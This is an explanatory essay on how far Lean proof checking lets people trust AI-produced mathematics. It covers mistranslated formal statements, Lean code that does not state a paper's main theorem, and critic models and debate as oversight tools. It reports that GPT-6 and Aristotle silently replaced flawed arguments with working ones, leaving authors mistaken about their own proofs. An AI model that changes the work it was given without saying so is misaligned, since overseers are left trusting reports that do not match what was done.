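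The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations. They find some by having AI systems try to prove or disprove every statement in the collection. When a system appears to settle an open problem, the maintainers inspect the result by hand and usually find that the statement was badly translated.

How much people must read to confirm a statement has little to do with the length of the proof.

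| Statement | What someone must read to confirm it |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | One line, using definitions already in Lean's main library |
| Hodge conjecture (not yet proved in Lean) | Over 10,000 lines on top of the library |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions, among 250,000 that the statement imports |

Mathematicians have carefully checked Lean's main library, Mathlib, so checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis took almost no new reading. The definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, however, come from an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system managed to prove it. A proof is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes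 that would make it easier to prove.

It helps if someone other than the prover has written the formal statement in advance, because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can get the statement wrong in a way that makes it easy to prove. A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. OpenAI took the statement for its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, almost unchanged from the DeepMind collection.

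Many of the October papers lacked this protection. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" in a list of papers could easily have assumed so. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only one of the paper's corollaries.

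Sometimes people have to decide what the problem is. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle proved one version of an Erdős problem whose published wording was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that members of an online forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably intended. GPT-5.2 Pro was asked the next day to extend the argument to that version, and it succeeded. A proof checker could not have determined which version was the right one, because both were valid theorems.

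Experts can also disagree about a problem that has an official description. In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object, which is part of a million-dollar prize problem. Five physicists later released the Lean code with their assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University website, objects that the code establishes existence only in a weak sense that the official description expressly rules out. The objection is that the theorem isn't the one the prize requires, not that Lean accepted a bad proof. The people who wrote and judge the problem have to decide whether the objection is correct.

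### A checked result and an understood one

Lean also checks only the proof it receives, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 a short, wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof with the correct factors, which compiled. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the original proof would have been misled.

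Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of the input to control a certain quantity, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and uses a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, but they say nobody has checked that argument. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

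They also show that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder in general than problems that computers provably can't solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't prevent people or AI from translating most actual papers well.

A repair can even go unnoticed. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized in Lean. The authors found a gap in the draft after the Lean version was finished, which confused them because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced a faulty construction with one that worked. Until then, they had been mistaken about why their theorem was true. The published paper uses Aristotle's version.

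The oversight ceiling is about correcting errors as well as detecting them, and a proof checker only detects them. It can point to the step that fails, but someone has to know how to fix it. If the proof is beyond their ability, they have to rely on an AI for the repair, though they can run the repair through the proof checker too. The Erdős paper relied on an AI for a repair without its authors knowing it.

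Even a correct proof can be hard to learn from. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, couldn't understand the October paper on one of the colleague's favourite problems. A Lean check can establish that such a paper's theorem is true, but it doesn't explain the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis has also been proved, but the proof is not yet understood. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying it for ideas they can use elsewhere. Anthropic has since made the proof easier to study by using Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. At 40 lines a page, it would still fill 1,900 pages.

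Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people who formalize mathematics understand it better and that their code records what they have understood. When an AI writes 17 million lines of code instead, the theorem is just as certain, but nobody gains the understanding that comes from writing them.

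### Work that no computer can check

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't transfer far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with open-ended work such as planning a wedding. One reason to expect such a gap is that a proof checker, unlike a human judge, can score millions of training attempts without getting tired or being charmed.

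The October manuscripts fit this picture. Lean could check the theorems but not the writing, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, Infobae reports. In the newsletter that covered the Riemann proof, thezvi also says that AI is still remarkably bad at writing.

There is some evidence on the other side, though none of it is strong. Choosing a question worth answering is an open-ended task, and several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its questions itself. They told Scientific American that certain questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

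Comparing a paper with its Lean code is also open-ended, because no program can certify that two arguments are the same. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 to compare the Navier–Stokes lemma with the code, it found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes and traced the difference to the two calculations. This was much easier than searching the whole paper, because they had told it which lemma to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation.

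Measurement may also explain part of the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. On verifiable tasks, a model's score keeps rising after it surpasses the people who set the tasks. People usually score open-ended tasks themselves, and their mistakes can hide an improvement. Still, much of the gap is probably a real difference in ability, because verifiable tasks are much easier to train on.

Researchers hope to use AI to help people check more of this work. A critic model, such as CriticGPT, points to a specific fault, so a person only has to confirm it. Someone who would never have noticed the sign error in OpenAI's paper might see it at once when shown the line. This assumes that people can tell real faults from invented ones, and that the critic doesn't miss the same faults as the model it reviews.

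In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In principle, this can reduce a dispute the judge couldn't settle to one the judge can. Suppose one system gives the total of 1,000 figures and the other says the total is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add them up. The first system must then state the total of each half, and the second must say which half's total is wrong. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single figure, which the judge can look up.

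The method depends on the honest system finding the mistake and the judge settling the last small question. Both are more likely for a long calculation than for a medical opinion. The argument must also divide into parts that are each either right or wrong. A proposal to reform a health service rests on dozens of uncertain considerations that support one another, and two debaters could go through all of them without reaching a single line for the judge to look up.
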